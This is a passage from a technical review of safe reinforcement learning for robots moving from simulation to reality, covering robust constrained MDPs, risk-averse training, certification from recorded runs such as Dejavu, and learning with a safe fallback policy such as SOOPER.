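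The proof relied on these updates never getting stuck at a poor policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can. Its counterexample has two models, three states and two actions. Always choosing the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always choosing the first. Yet any small shift from the second action towards the first raises the worst-case cost, because a change that helps under one model does more harm under the other. An algorithm that starts at the bad policy and takes small steps stays close to it.

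The 2024 paper now carries an erratum stating that its main result is incorrect. In 2025, As and colleagues had cited that result as a formal guarantee of both safety and optimality. The algorithm may still be useful in practice. In the original tests on small, randomly generated problems, it quickly found feasible policies with good objective values, while the usual method sometimes found no feasible policy.

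A better algorithm probably can't fully restore the guarantee. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of models, which is what domain randomization provides, and where any one policy's worst-case cost is easy to compute. For robust CMDPs with several constraints, they showed that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, including for rectangular sets. That question is easier with a single cost budget d and a rectangular set, because existing methods can compute the lowest possible worst-case cost and compare it with d. They also identified conditions under which small updates succeed, such as when every policy has exactly one worst model.

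*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead allows mixed policies. A mixed policy is a list of ordinary policies with a probability for each. The robot draws one at the start of a run and follows it to the end. With mixed policies, solving the constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the right penalty for violations and maximizing the reward minus that penalty. This property is called strong duality, and the proof requires that some policy meet the constraints by some margin. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current penalty and adjusting the penalty.

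*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) objects that mixing policies redefines the problem, and that strong duality may fail without mixing. The difference matters for a first deployment because a mixture that splits its time equally between a policy with a cost of 0.02 and one with a cost of 0.18 meets a budget of 0.1 on average, but the first run may well use the one that exceeds the budget.

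Zhang and colleagues could prove that the whole procedure is efficient for only one kind of uncertainty set. In this set, the simulator's model applies at each step with probability 1 − β, and with probability β the next state can be anything. They also assume a fail state, from which the robot never recovers and earns nothing more. Their constraints require safety scores to stay above a threshold, so the fail state is the worst outcome for both safety and reward. The same model is therefore the worst case for both, and the calculation reduces to an ordinary constrained problem with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − β).

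In a simulated car-racing task, Zhang and colleagues lowered the discount factor in training from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90. The resulting policies met more of the constraints when the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering changed. They also proved that, for uncertainty sets in general, the common methods that improve a policy by picking the best action separately in each state cannot be relied on to find the best policy for a given penalty on constraint violations.

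*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds how much harm each training update can do. Its algorithm first improves the worst-case reward without moving far from the current policy, then adjusts the result to meet the worst-case constraint. It handles continuous states, which a real robot needs. The paper's theorem bounds both the loss of worst-case reward and the constraint violation after each update, and both bounds shrink with the permitted step size δ. The theorem assumes a rectangular uncertainty set and a procedure that finds the worst models to within a small error.

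These limits are far too loose to certify a robot. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the formula allows a violation of more than 90,000, although the constrained discounted total can't exceed 100. The theorem also doesn't show that the final policy is near-optimal. Its main value is to explain why small, corrected updates are a sensible way to train.

### Averaging with extra weight on bad models

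The RAMU method in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies a risk measure to a probability distribution over models instead of searching for a worst model. A risk measure is a way of averaging that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

For each recorded step, the training program makes five altered copies of the next state by stretching or shrinking the change in each component by up to 20%. It estimates the future cost from each copy and takes an average weighted by rank. With the risk measure used in the main experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, from the highest estimate to the lowest. If the estimates are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ordinary average is 4 and the weighted average is about 6.3. RAMU treats reward the same way, except that the lowest estimate gets the largest weight.

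Queeney and Benosman proved that this is equivalent to optimizing against the worst distribution in a set of reweighted versions of the original distribution. Reweighting can't add physics that the original distribution rules out, so the theorem gives no protection if that distribution doesn't cover the real robot. Even if it does, the theorem limits an average over models, not the cost under each one. If the real robot behaves like the copy with a future cost of 10, an estimate of 6.3 is too low. Queeney and Benosman caution that safety depends on the distribution and risk measure that the user chooses.

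In tests on five simulated control tasks with altered physics, RAMU's policies met the safety budget in 80% of cases, compared with 51% for the same training without RAMU, and earned 8% more reward on average. Domain randomization met the budget in 76% of cases when it varied the same physical parameter as the tests, but only 55% when it varied a different one. RAMU's training used no information about what would change, but its policies still broke the budget in one case out of five.

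Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also aim to keep a policy safe when the physics changes. They train the policy in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, make it robust there, and then transfer it. Earlier guarantees for this kind of transfer required the safety-related physics to stay the same. Zubia and colleagues allow it to change, under what they call a mild assumption, and report that their policies remained safe after the transfer. They claim a guarantee of safety but not of reward.

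### The case for guaranteeing safety only

As and colleagues accept that worst-case methods are theoretically sound, but argue that they are hard to scale and that roboticists rarely use them because they would have to change their training programs substantially. Sun and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, has to estimate one worst-case model for reward and another for cost before every update, whereas SPiDR only alters the recorded cost. This objection is weaker against RAMU, which changes only how the program estimates future reward and cost, but RAMU depends on a family of learning algorithms that update these estimates step by step.

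The 2026 hardness results strengthen the case for penalized training because they suggest that part of the difficulty is fundamental. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest problems of a given type, and a typical robot's problem may be much easier. Finding the best policy is also hard with penalized training, but its guarantee doesn't depend on finding it.

Robust CMDPs can provide a safety guarantee of this kind too. Engineers can run a finished policy in each of a finite set of simulators, estimate its cost in each, and check that the highest estimate is within the budget. If one of the simulators matches the real system, a policy that passes this check is safe, up to the error in the estimates.

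Mistakes about safety and performance also have different consequences. Engineers may discover that a safety guarantee is wrong when the car hits an obstacle, whereas a safe policy that performs badly gives them a slow or unfinished run, after which they can go back to the simulator. Poor performance is sometimes dangerous, as when a search-and-rescue drone flies so slowly that its battery runs out before it gets back. Engineers should include such dangers in the cost so that the safety guarantee covers them.

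## Testing each policy on recorded real-world data before it acts

Penalized training and worst-case optimization protect the real robot only if engineers correctly estimate how far their simulators are from reality. Engineers who already have a safe policy running on the robot can instead check each new policy against real data. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, uses recorded runs of the safe policy to bound a new policy's cost before the new policy acts.

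Testing a policy on real data, rather than trusting the procedure that trained it, can expose errors that every simulator shares. If all the race car's simulators omit the same tire forces, for example, SPiDR's penalty is too small, and nothing in training reveals the problem. Recorded runs of the real car reflect those forces. A test on these recordings is valid however bad the simulator was, and whether the policy came from SPiDR, a robust CMDP solver or guesswork. A policy can also pass this test even if a cautious penalty would have excluded it.

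### Judging one policy by another's runs

The records show what happened when the baseline acted, but the candidate would have acted differently. If the baseline chooses its actions partly at random, it will sometimes do what the candidate would do, and engineers can give those runs more weight, a method called importance weighting.

Suppose the baseline brakes early in 80% of runs and late in 20%, while the candidate would brake late half the time. Early braking has a penalty of 0, and late braking has an average penalty of 0.1. In 100 recorded runs the baseline brakes late about 20 times, so its average penalty is 0.02. To estimate the candidate's average penalty, we count each late run 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each early run 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted average is 20 × 2.5 × 0.1/100 = 0.05, which matches the candidate's expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.1.

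A real run contains many actions, so the ratios multiply. Let w_t be the product, over steps 0 to t, of the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the baseline's probability of choosing it. Then

C_real(candidate) = E[w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …],

where the average is over the baseline's runs on the real system. The weight on each cost includes only the actions up to that step, since later actions can't have caused it.

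This formula doesn't require a model of the robot. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the physical system's state-transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. This leaves only the action probabilities, which engineers can compute from the two networks.

The method's weakness is that small differences compound. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the baseline to choose each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so that run counts as much as 131 runs with a weight of 1. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight falls to 0.006. Most runs include both higher and lower ratios. When ratios of 1.05 and 0.95 are equally common, the variance of the weight is about 0.28 after 100 steps and 11 after 1,000. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, it is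 about 50 after 100 steps and 10¹⁷ after 1,000, and no realistic number of runs would give a useful estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes this exponential growth as a well-known drawback.

Candidates therefore have to stay close to the baseline. During training in the simulator, Tangri and Calliess reduce a candidate's reward when its action probabilities differ from the baseline's. The safety guarantee doesn't require this penalty, but few candidates would pass the test without it.

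### The origin of the safety test

In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used recorded runs of other policies to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected reward. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), they used this bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. Their algorithm chooses one candidate using a fifth of the recorded runs and tests it on the rest. The test needs separate data because the policy that looks best on a set of runs usually owes some of its apparent advantage to luck. If the lower bound on the candidate's expected reward is at least as high as a level set by the user, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

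In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, the strictest version of HCPI improved the policy with 900 recorded runs. Versions that used approximate statistics needed far fewer, as few as 50. All versions wrongly classified a policy as safe in less than 0.6% of cases, below the test's limit of 5%.

"Safe" in HCPI meant that reward would not fall below the chosen level. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), separated harm from reward. Their Seldonian algorithms, which they named after a fictional character, let the user supply a measure g that is positive for unacceptable solutions, and must satisfy

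Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns from data D, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The algorithm has to meet this constraint, but only has to try to do well on the main objective. This is the same division between guaranteed safety and unguaranteed performance as in SPiDR.

One example was a policy for choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

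Dejavu applies a safety test to a policy's expected cost. Because its candidate policies come from a simulator, it can use all the recorded runs for testing.

### Capping the weights

Dejavu's statistical test needs a known upper limit on the value of each run, but importance weights have no natural limit. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weight w_t, using a cap of about 2.72 in their experiments.

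Capping the weights can only lower the estimated cost, so an upper bound computed from that estimate can make an unsafe policy look safer. Dejavu's proof therefore assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap. HCPI also caps its weighted values, but it computes a lower bound on reward, so the cap makes its test stricter.

Engineers can check this assumption by averaging the capped weights over the baseline's runs. Tangri and Calliess call this average the retained mass. Without a cap, it would be exactly 1 at every step. If it is below 1, the cap has reduced some weights, and the shortfall gives an upper limit on how much the estimate understates the cost.

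Capping each step's ratio separately, as some learning algorithms do, would be worse. If each ratio were capped at 1, no weight could exceed 1, so a candidate's estimated cost could never be higher than the baseline's, and every candidate would look at least as safe as the policy it was meant to replace.

Recorded runs also end after some number of steps H, so the test adds the largest discounted cost that could follow, which is γ^H/(1 − γ) when a step costs at most 1. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps but 37 for runs of 100 steps. Short recordings are therefore useless unless the task ends when the recording does.

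### Why engineers can check after every batch

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of runs in advance. If engineers check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it is favorable, each check gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. Dejavu avoids this problem with a method from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020).

Imagine a gambler who bets that the candidate is safe. We divide each run's weighted cost by its largest possible value, so that the result Y lies between 0 and 1, and we let m be the budget on the same scale, less the allowance for costs after the recording ends. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each run multiplies it by

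1 + b(m − Y),

where b is the size of the bet. The gambler gains if the run costs less than m and loses if it costs more. The bet can depend on earlier runs but not on the current one, and it must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative.

If the candidate is unsafe, Y is above m on average, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is then at most α. To see why, suppose many gamblers play this game and each stops on reaching 1/α. Their average wealth can't exceed 1. If a fraction p of them reach 1/α, they alone contribute p/α to the average, so p can't exceed α.

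A candidate therefore passes when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. If α is 0.0375, the target is 26.7. With m = 0.5, and a bet of 1 and a cost of 0.1 in every run, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 per run and passes the target on the tenth. The limit on the probability covers the whole game, so engineers can check after each batch and stop whenever they like.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run one such game for every possible value of the mean. The values at which the gambler has not yet reached 1/α form a confidence set, and the largest of them, converted back to the original scale, gives an upper bound U_n on the candidate's weighted cost after n runs. Theorem 4.7 in Tangri and Calliess's paper gives the guarantee for a single test with failure allowance α_k, which stops after N runs:

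Pr(C_real(candidate) > U_N + the allowance for later costs) ≤ α_k.

The candidate passes only if the right-hand side of the bracketed inequality is at most d, so an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most α_k.

The theorem requires limited costs, weights below the cap, and a candidate that was trained and chosen without using the current baseline's records or test results. Engineers therefore can't recalibrate the simulator with those records and then test the resulting policy on them. This is a serious drawback, because the records are often their most recent real data.

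### One failure allowance for endless tests

Engineers who keep improving a robot will run many tests, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. The iterative version of HCPI deploys one policy after another. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at 2δ, where δ is the chance of error allowed in each test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

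The remedy is to fix a total allowance α and give each test a smaller share than the last, so that the shares never add up to more than α. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) study such rules for scientists who test an unlimited series of hypotheses. In the simplest schedule Tangri and Calliess describe, the successive shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of α, and these fractions add up to 1. The table shows the result for α = 0.075.

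| Test | Share of α | Failure allowance | Wealth needed to pass | Data needed, relative to the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 0.0375 | 27 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 0.0125 | 80 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 1/12 | 0.00625 | 160 | 1.5 |
| 10th | 1/110 | 0.00068 | 1,467 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that the gambler's wealth grows at the same rate in every test. Because wealth grows exponentially, the tenth test needs only about twice as much data as the first, even though its allowance is less than a fiftieth as large.

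Dejavu also reuses the allowance of any test that a candidate passes, a procedure Tian and Ramdas call online fallback. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance of at least one unsafe deployment. If the candidate that passed is safe, its test caused no unsafe deployment, so the allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, an unsafe deployment has already happened, and further ones don't change the probability of having at least one. Tian and Ramdas found that reuse helps little when successes are spread evenly through the series and more when they cluster at the start. In an unbroken run of successes, Dejavu's allowance levels off at about 0.65α, which is 0.048 here, instead of shrinking towards zero.

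When a candidate fails, Dejavu tests the next one on the same records and collects more runs only if necessary. Because these tests share data, Dejavu must fix their allowances before recording begins, so it holds back part of each share for later candidates. With α = 0.075, the first test gets 0.01875 instead of the 0.0375 in the table. If the first candidate passes, the next test gets 0.027.

Theorem 5.1 gives the guarantee for the whole series:

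Pr(any policy ever deployed has a real cost above d) ≤ α₀ + α,

where α₀ is the largest allowed chance that the initial baseline was unsafe. Tangri and Calliess set α₀ to 0.025 and α to 0.075, for a total of 10% over the life of the system, however many policies it deploys.

### What a bad simulator costs

The test doesn't use the simulator, so the simulator's quality doesn't affect the guarantee, but it does affect how much real data the test needs. A candidate trained in a poor simulator is likely to have a real cost close to or above the budget. The gambler's wealth then grows slowly or shrinks, and the test takes longer. An unsafe candidate has only the small allowed chance of being certified by mistake, however much data the test uses.

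Even good candidates need a lot of data. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a simulated two-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it runs faster than 3.21 m/s, and the budget is 5. With a cap of 2.72 and γ = 0.99, a single run could have a weighted cost of 272. The budget is less than 2% of that range, so the gambler gains less than 1% per run even if the candidate never exceeds the speed limit. By their formulas, a candidate with no cost needs at least 427 recorded runs to pass the first test, and one with an expected cost of 4 needs at least 2,100 on average.

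Tangri and Calliess allow up to 1,024 new runs per test. A candidate needs an expected cost below about 2.9 to pass the first test within that limit on average. Dejavu therefore tends to reject policies that are safe but use most of the budget, much as a large penalty excludes them in SPiDR. To save data, the program also stops a test early when the gambler's wealth is unlikely to reach the target in the remaining runs. Stopping early may discard a good candidate, but it can't cause an unsafe one to pass.

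### Results in sim-to-sim tests

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with other methods on three sim-to-sim tasks, in which a second simulator stood in for the real system. The training simulator was deliberately optimistic, so policies tended to incur higher costs in the second simulator than in training.

| Task | A step costs 1 when the robot is | Budget | Differences in the stand-in | Mean retained mass |
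|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, mass up to 10% lower, damping up to 20% lower | 0.80 |
| Navigation | in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, commands one step late | 0.92 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.98 |

They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The methods that used data from the stand-in could collect about 10 million steps in the first two tasks and 1 million in the third. At 50 steps per second, a real robot would need about 56 hours to take 10 million steps, not counting the time to reset it after each of 10,000 runs.

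Dejavu stayed within its lifetime failure allowance in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was also safe, but its policies barely improved. Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty weight for each task. It stayed safe without training on data from the stand-in, but earned less reward than Dejavu. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an established algorithm, trained directly in the stand-in. It earned the most reward but often exceeded the budget. CPO limits the size of the violation at each update but doesn't prevent violations.

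The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the benefit of the betting method, because Dejavu trained each candidate on 4.1 million simulated steps, whereas HCPI had to find its candidates from 64 recorded runs per round. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10% limit on failures, since a method that failed in 14% of cases would still have a 5% chance of no failures in 20 seeds.

The retained mass is a more serious concern. It was below 1 in every task, so the weights reached the cap and the condition behind both theorems didn't hold. In the running task, the weights lost a fifth of their mass on average. If the estimated cost fell in proportion, a candidate with a true cost of 6 would appear to cost 4.8, which is within the budget of 5. The bias could be larger if the capped runs had the highest costs. The policies may have stayed safe because the test's upper bound is usually far above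 its estimate, which leaves room for some bias. The results therefore support Dejavu as a practical method, but the theorems don't strictly cover them.

### Certificates from simulated runs

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, also certify a finished policy, but their samples come from a simulator. They trained controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. Their program draws random starting states and disturbances, simulates the policy under each, and checks whether any run violates a safety limit or earns too little reward. If none does, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of such runs would fail. For this, 459 runs are enough, because a policy that fails 1% of the time has just under a 1% chance of passing them all.

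If the program finds failures, it adds them to the training set and training resumes. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. For the cart, the final region was 6 times as large as the one a standard mathematical method could certify, and for the drone it was 224 times as large.

This certificate covers reward as well as safety, and it limits the share of runs with any violation, not just the average cost, but it applies only to the simulator. When Curcio and colleagues ran the verified policies on a real cart and a real drone, the policies worked well, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The mathematically certified controller failed on the drone in the same wind. These trials are encouraging, but they don't certify the policies on hardware, and Curcio and colleagues leave tighter links between verification and real-world guarantees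 to future work.

Their experiments show why such links matter. Two earlier versions of the drone policy passed verification for the initial, smaller region but failed a waypoint course in a second, more detailed simulator, although the course may have taken the drone outside that region. The 99% confidence applies to a single verification, but the training loop can verify many versions of a policy. Unless the 1% error allowance is divided among those verifications, the chance that a bad version eventually passes grows with each attempt, as it does in the iterative version of HCPI.

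Dejavu's certificate would apply to the real robot because its samples would be collected on that robot, but so far Tangri and Calliess have reported only sim-to-sim tests.

### What the real system has to provide

Importance weighting works only if the baseline sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take. Many conventional controllers always give the same command in the same state, so their records can't be used this way to judge a policy that would give a different one. Engineers would have to add random variation to the real robot's actions and make sure the varied policy was still safe. Even then, each candidate can differ only slightly from the baseline. A policy that passes becomes the new baseline, so large improvements are possible over many rounds, but each round needs fresh records.

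The runs must also be independent and begin from the same distribution of starting states, so someone usually has to reset the robot each time. The physics must stay the same from recording through deployment. Worn tires or a new floor can invalidate a certificate. Thomas and colleagues caution that HCPI's guarantees become approximate when the system changes over time, and Tangri and Calliess list continuous operation and changing dynamics as problems for future work.

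On the other hand, Thomas and colleagues point out that HCPI works even when the robot's sensors capture only part of its state, because the unknown physics still cancels out of the importance weights. Motor lag, which can violate the conditions of SPiDR's theorem, is therefore less of a problem for importance weighting.

Dejavu's most important requirement is a safe baseline, so it can't help with the first policy deployed. Engineers can verify an initial policy from its own runs on the robot, but then it acts before anyone has shown it to be safe. Tangri and Calliess trained the initial policy in simulation with a budget of 0.5 instead of 5 for the running task and 1 instead of 8 for the navigation task. They chose these budgets by trying policies under the most adverse physics in the stand-in's range, then checked the chosen policy with 256 runs in the stand-in. On a real robot, engineers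 would need another reason to believe those 256 runs would be safe, such as a conventional controller's long record or a guarantee from penalized training.

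## Keeping a safe fallback policy while learning on the real system

Tangri and Calliess keep a new policy off the robot until it has passed their test, and the test works only for policies close to the one already running. If a safe policy is ready to take over in the middle of a run, the robot can try a policy that nobody has shown to be safe, as long as the switch comes early enough. The simulation-trained policy serves as the fallback. It has to be safe, but it can be slow, because the robot learns to perform well during real runs.

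A good argument for dividing the work this way is that real runs can provide information about the policies that training discarded, which a zero-shot method lacks. In the earlier race car example, a few real runs that come close to skidding would show how the tires behave, and if they grip, the car can take the fast route that the penalty ruled out. Excessive caution in simulation then makes the robot slow for some early runs instead of permanently.

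*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version of this idea, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL).

### A learned model with error bars

SOOPER fits a model of the robot's dynamics to data from all its real runs (episodes) so far. After n episodes, the model predicts the next state from state s and action a as μ_n(s, a), with an uncertainty σ_n(s, a) for each component. SOOPER treats dynamics as plausible if they stay within β_n · σ_n of this prediction for every state and action, where β_n is large enough that the range can be trusted to contain the true dynamics.

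Before the first real run, the range can come from a simulator and a bound on its error. If the simulator predicts that the car will be at 2.00 m and the sim-to-real gap is at most 5 cm, every position from 1.95 to 2.05 m is plausible. Real data then narrow the range. The theory assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay inside this range at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

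In practice, the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their predictions serves as σ_n. SPiDR also uses an ensemble, but its members are simulators with different parameters, and their predictions still differ however long the robot runs. SOOPER's networks all fit the same real data, so their predictions usually converge wherever the robot has been.

### The pessimistic cost of falling back

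To decide when to switch, the program needs an upper limit on what the fallback would cost from the robot's current state. The exact answer is the highest cost under any plausible model, which is too hard to compute. Wendl and colleagues avoid the search in much the same way as SPiDR, by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t · (c(s_t, a_t) + κ · ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖)].

Here the robot starts in state s, takes action a and follows the fallback from then on, with the next states coming from the model's best predictions plus random noise. ‖σ_n‖ is the overall size of the uncertainty, and κ converts it into cost. (The paper writes κ as a λ with a subscript, but it is separate from SPiDR's penalty weight.)

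For the proof, κ has to be

κ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β/σ_noise,

where C̄ is at least the largest cost of a single step, m is the number of components in the state, β is the final value of β_n, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise in the real dynamics. The noise appears because it blurs the difference between two models. If two predictions are 1 mm apart and the noise is 1 cm, the resulting next states are almost indistinguishable. With less noise they are easier to tell apart, and the penalty has to be larger.

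This value of κ is far too large to use. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, it is 5,940, so an uncertainty of just 0.001 adds almost 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. Engineers have to choose a smaller value, for which the theorem no longer strictly applies. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on a simulated cart-and-pole task, and the larger of these consistently kept the cost within budget without much loss of reward.

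### When the fallback takes over

At every step, the program adds the discounted cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback policy. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a run has already cost 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, discounted back to the start of the run, is 3.5, the total is 9.5 and the learner continues. If the estimate is 4.5, the total would be 10.5, so the fallback acts instead. The switch comes in time because the previous action passed the same test, which already allowed for the cost of falling back from wherever that action was likely to lead.

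The remaining cost is calculated as if the fallback will control every later step, so it doesn't depend on what the learner would do after the current action. Even if the learner would skid around the next obstacle, the program intervenes only when the learner proposes an action from which the fallback might not recover within the budget. The learner can therefore be a half-trained network, and it can differ from the fallback far more than Dejavu's importance weights would allow.

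Once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends. The paper's main text leaves this condition out of the rule, but the proof in the appendix relies on it. If control could pass back and forth, the robot might not follow the fallback to the end, so the cost of doing so would no longer apply.

### The safety theorem and a gap in its proof

Let π̄_n be the combination of learned policy, switching rule and fallback that runs in episode n. Theorem 1 in Wendl and colleagues' paper states that

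Pr(C_real(π̄_n) ≤ d in every episode n) ≥ 1 − δ.

A single failure allowance δ covers all the episodes because they all depend on the same event, namely that the true dynamics stay within the plausible range. Dejavu instead has to divide its allowance among its tests.

The theorem makes four numbered assumptions, in addition to a well-calibrated model:

1. The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
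2. The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
3. The dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, with a known limit on their complexity.
4. The fallback is safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

The jump in the race car's cost at the edge of the arena breaks the second assumption. The first assumption seems less critical, because the policies still met their budgets in simulation when Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1.

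A more serious problem is that the switching rule counts past harm but not past risks that caused no harm. For example, suppose a car earns more reward by driving close to a wall, where random drift gives it a 5% chance of a collision at every step. A collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. The fallback would steer away from the wall at once, at no cost, and the learned model is exactly right, so there is no penalty. Until the car hits the wall, its accumulated cost is 0 and the next action adds at most 0.05 in expected cost, so every action passes the test. The car will almost certainly hit the wall eventually. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted cost is 0.83, more than eight times the budget.

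The published proof does not seem to cover this case. It bounds the cost of switching at a given step by averaging over all the states the robot might have reached. But the rule switches mainly in bad states, and in good states the learner continues and uses the remaining budget to take new risks. Theorem 1 is therefore too strong as stated.

The expected overshoot is limited, though, because the last action before the switch passed the test. It can't exceed the amount by which one step's random outcome can raise the fallback's cost above the average the test allowed for. That amount is small on an open floor and zero if every action has a predictable result, but next to an obstacle it can be the full cost of a collision.

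A natural fix is to count each risk against the budget when the robot takes it, whether or not harm follows. In the wall example, the first two steps would use 0.0985 of the 0.1 budget, and the fallback would take over before the third.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

The approach depends on the fourth assumption, that the fallback meets the budget under every plausible model before its first run on the real robot. Zero-shot methods aim to supply such a fallback. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the fallbacks for all their sim-to-sim tests, and they mention worst-case optimization and learning from recorded data as other possible sources.

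The switching rule can't keep the system safe if the fallback is unsafe. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback's real cost is 12. Real data may eventually reveal this, but when the pessimistic estimate exceeds the budget at the start of a run, the rule switches to the fallback, which is itself over budget.

Counting violations in one simulator is a poor way to check the assumption. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compared three policies on a real arm and in matching simulated scenes, with 30 runs for each of twelve combinations of policy and setting. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for violations. A rate measured over 30 runs can easily be off by nine percentage points, which weakens any correlation, but the success rates came from equally small samples. The same kinds of accident occurred in both places, such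 as knocking an object over while opening a drawer, so the simulator helped show what could go wrong, though not how often.

### How the learner earns more reward

SOOPER trains the learned policy inside the learned model, where accidents are harmless. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would bring in the fallback, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. If that estimate is 3, training favors a route worth 6 that never triggers the switch, but it favors handing over to the fallback if the best such route is worth 2.

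This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a reward and no separate budget, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. It also lets the learner find out where the limits are. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and in two simulated tasks it kept incurring high costs.

The learner also gets a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes, so the uncertainty that raises the fallback's pessimistic cost also raises the learner's reward. The robot therefore goes as close to poorly understood states as the switching rule allows. The data it collects there lower the penalty, which may open up routes that the rule used to block. Without the bonus, the learner could miss these routes, since the states leading to them may earn little reward. On the cart task, the learner missed good policies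 when the bonus was too small and wasted runs on exploration when it was too large.

Theorem 2 concerns regret, the total reward lost by not following the best safe policy π* from the first episode. After N episodes it is

R(N) = Σ [J_real(π*) − J_real(π̄_n)],

where the sum runs over n = 1, …, N. Under the same assumptions, and if π* leaves at least a sliver of the budget unused, the theorem states that R(N) grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) · √N with probability at least 1 − δ. Γ is the maximal information gain, which measures how much about N · log N observations could teach the model. If Γ stayed constant, the average loss per episode would shrink like 1/√N, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many episodes. Γ does grow, and if it grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound no longer shows that the average loss shrinks at all. For very smooth dynamics it grows more slowly than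 that.

The bound covers the reward earned while learning, whereas some earlier methods first explore without regard to the task and guarantee a good policy only at the end. Theorem 2 also states that every episode meets the budget, which relies on Theorem 1.

### Simulated tasks and the race car

Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on five sim-to-sim tasks, including a walking humanoid and the race car. They compared it with CRPO and the primal-dual method, which engineers might otherwise use to fine-tune a policy, and with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. All methods started from the same initial policy, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning in every task, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the budget.

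In another experiment, learning was faster with a trained fallback than with an emergency brake. A simulated robot had learned to reach a goal with a radius of 0.3, and the researchers then halved the radius, which made the goal harder to find. SOOPER used the old policy as its fallback, while SAILR used a hand-written braking rule, which kept the robot within its safety limit. Policies that started from scratch didn't learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a fallback to protect them. The old policy helps partly because it already heads roughly toward the goal.

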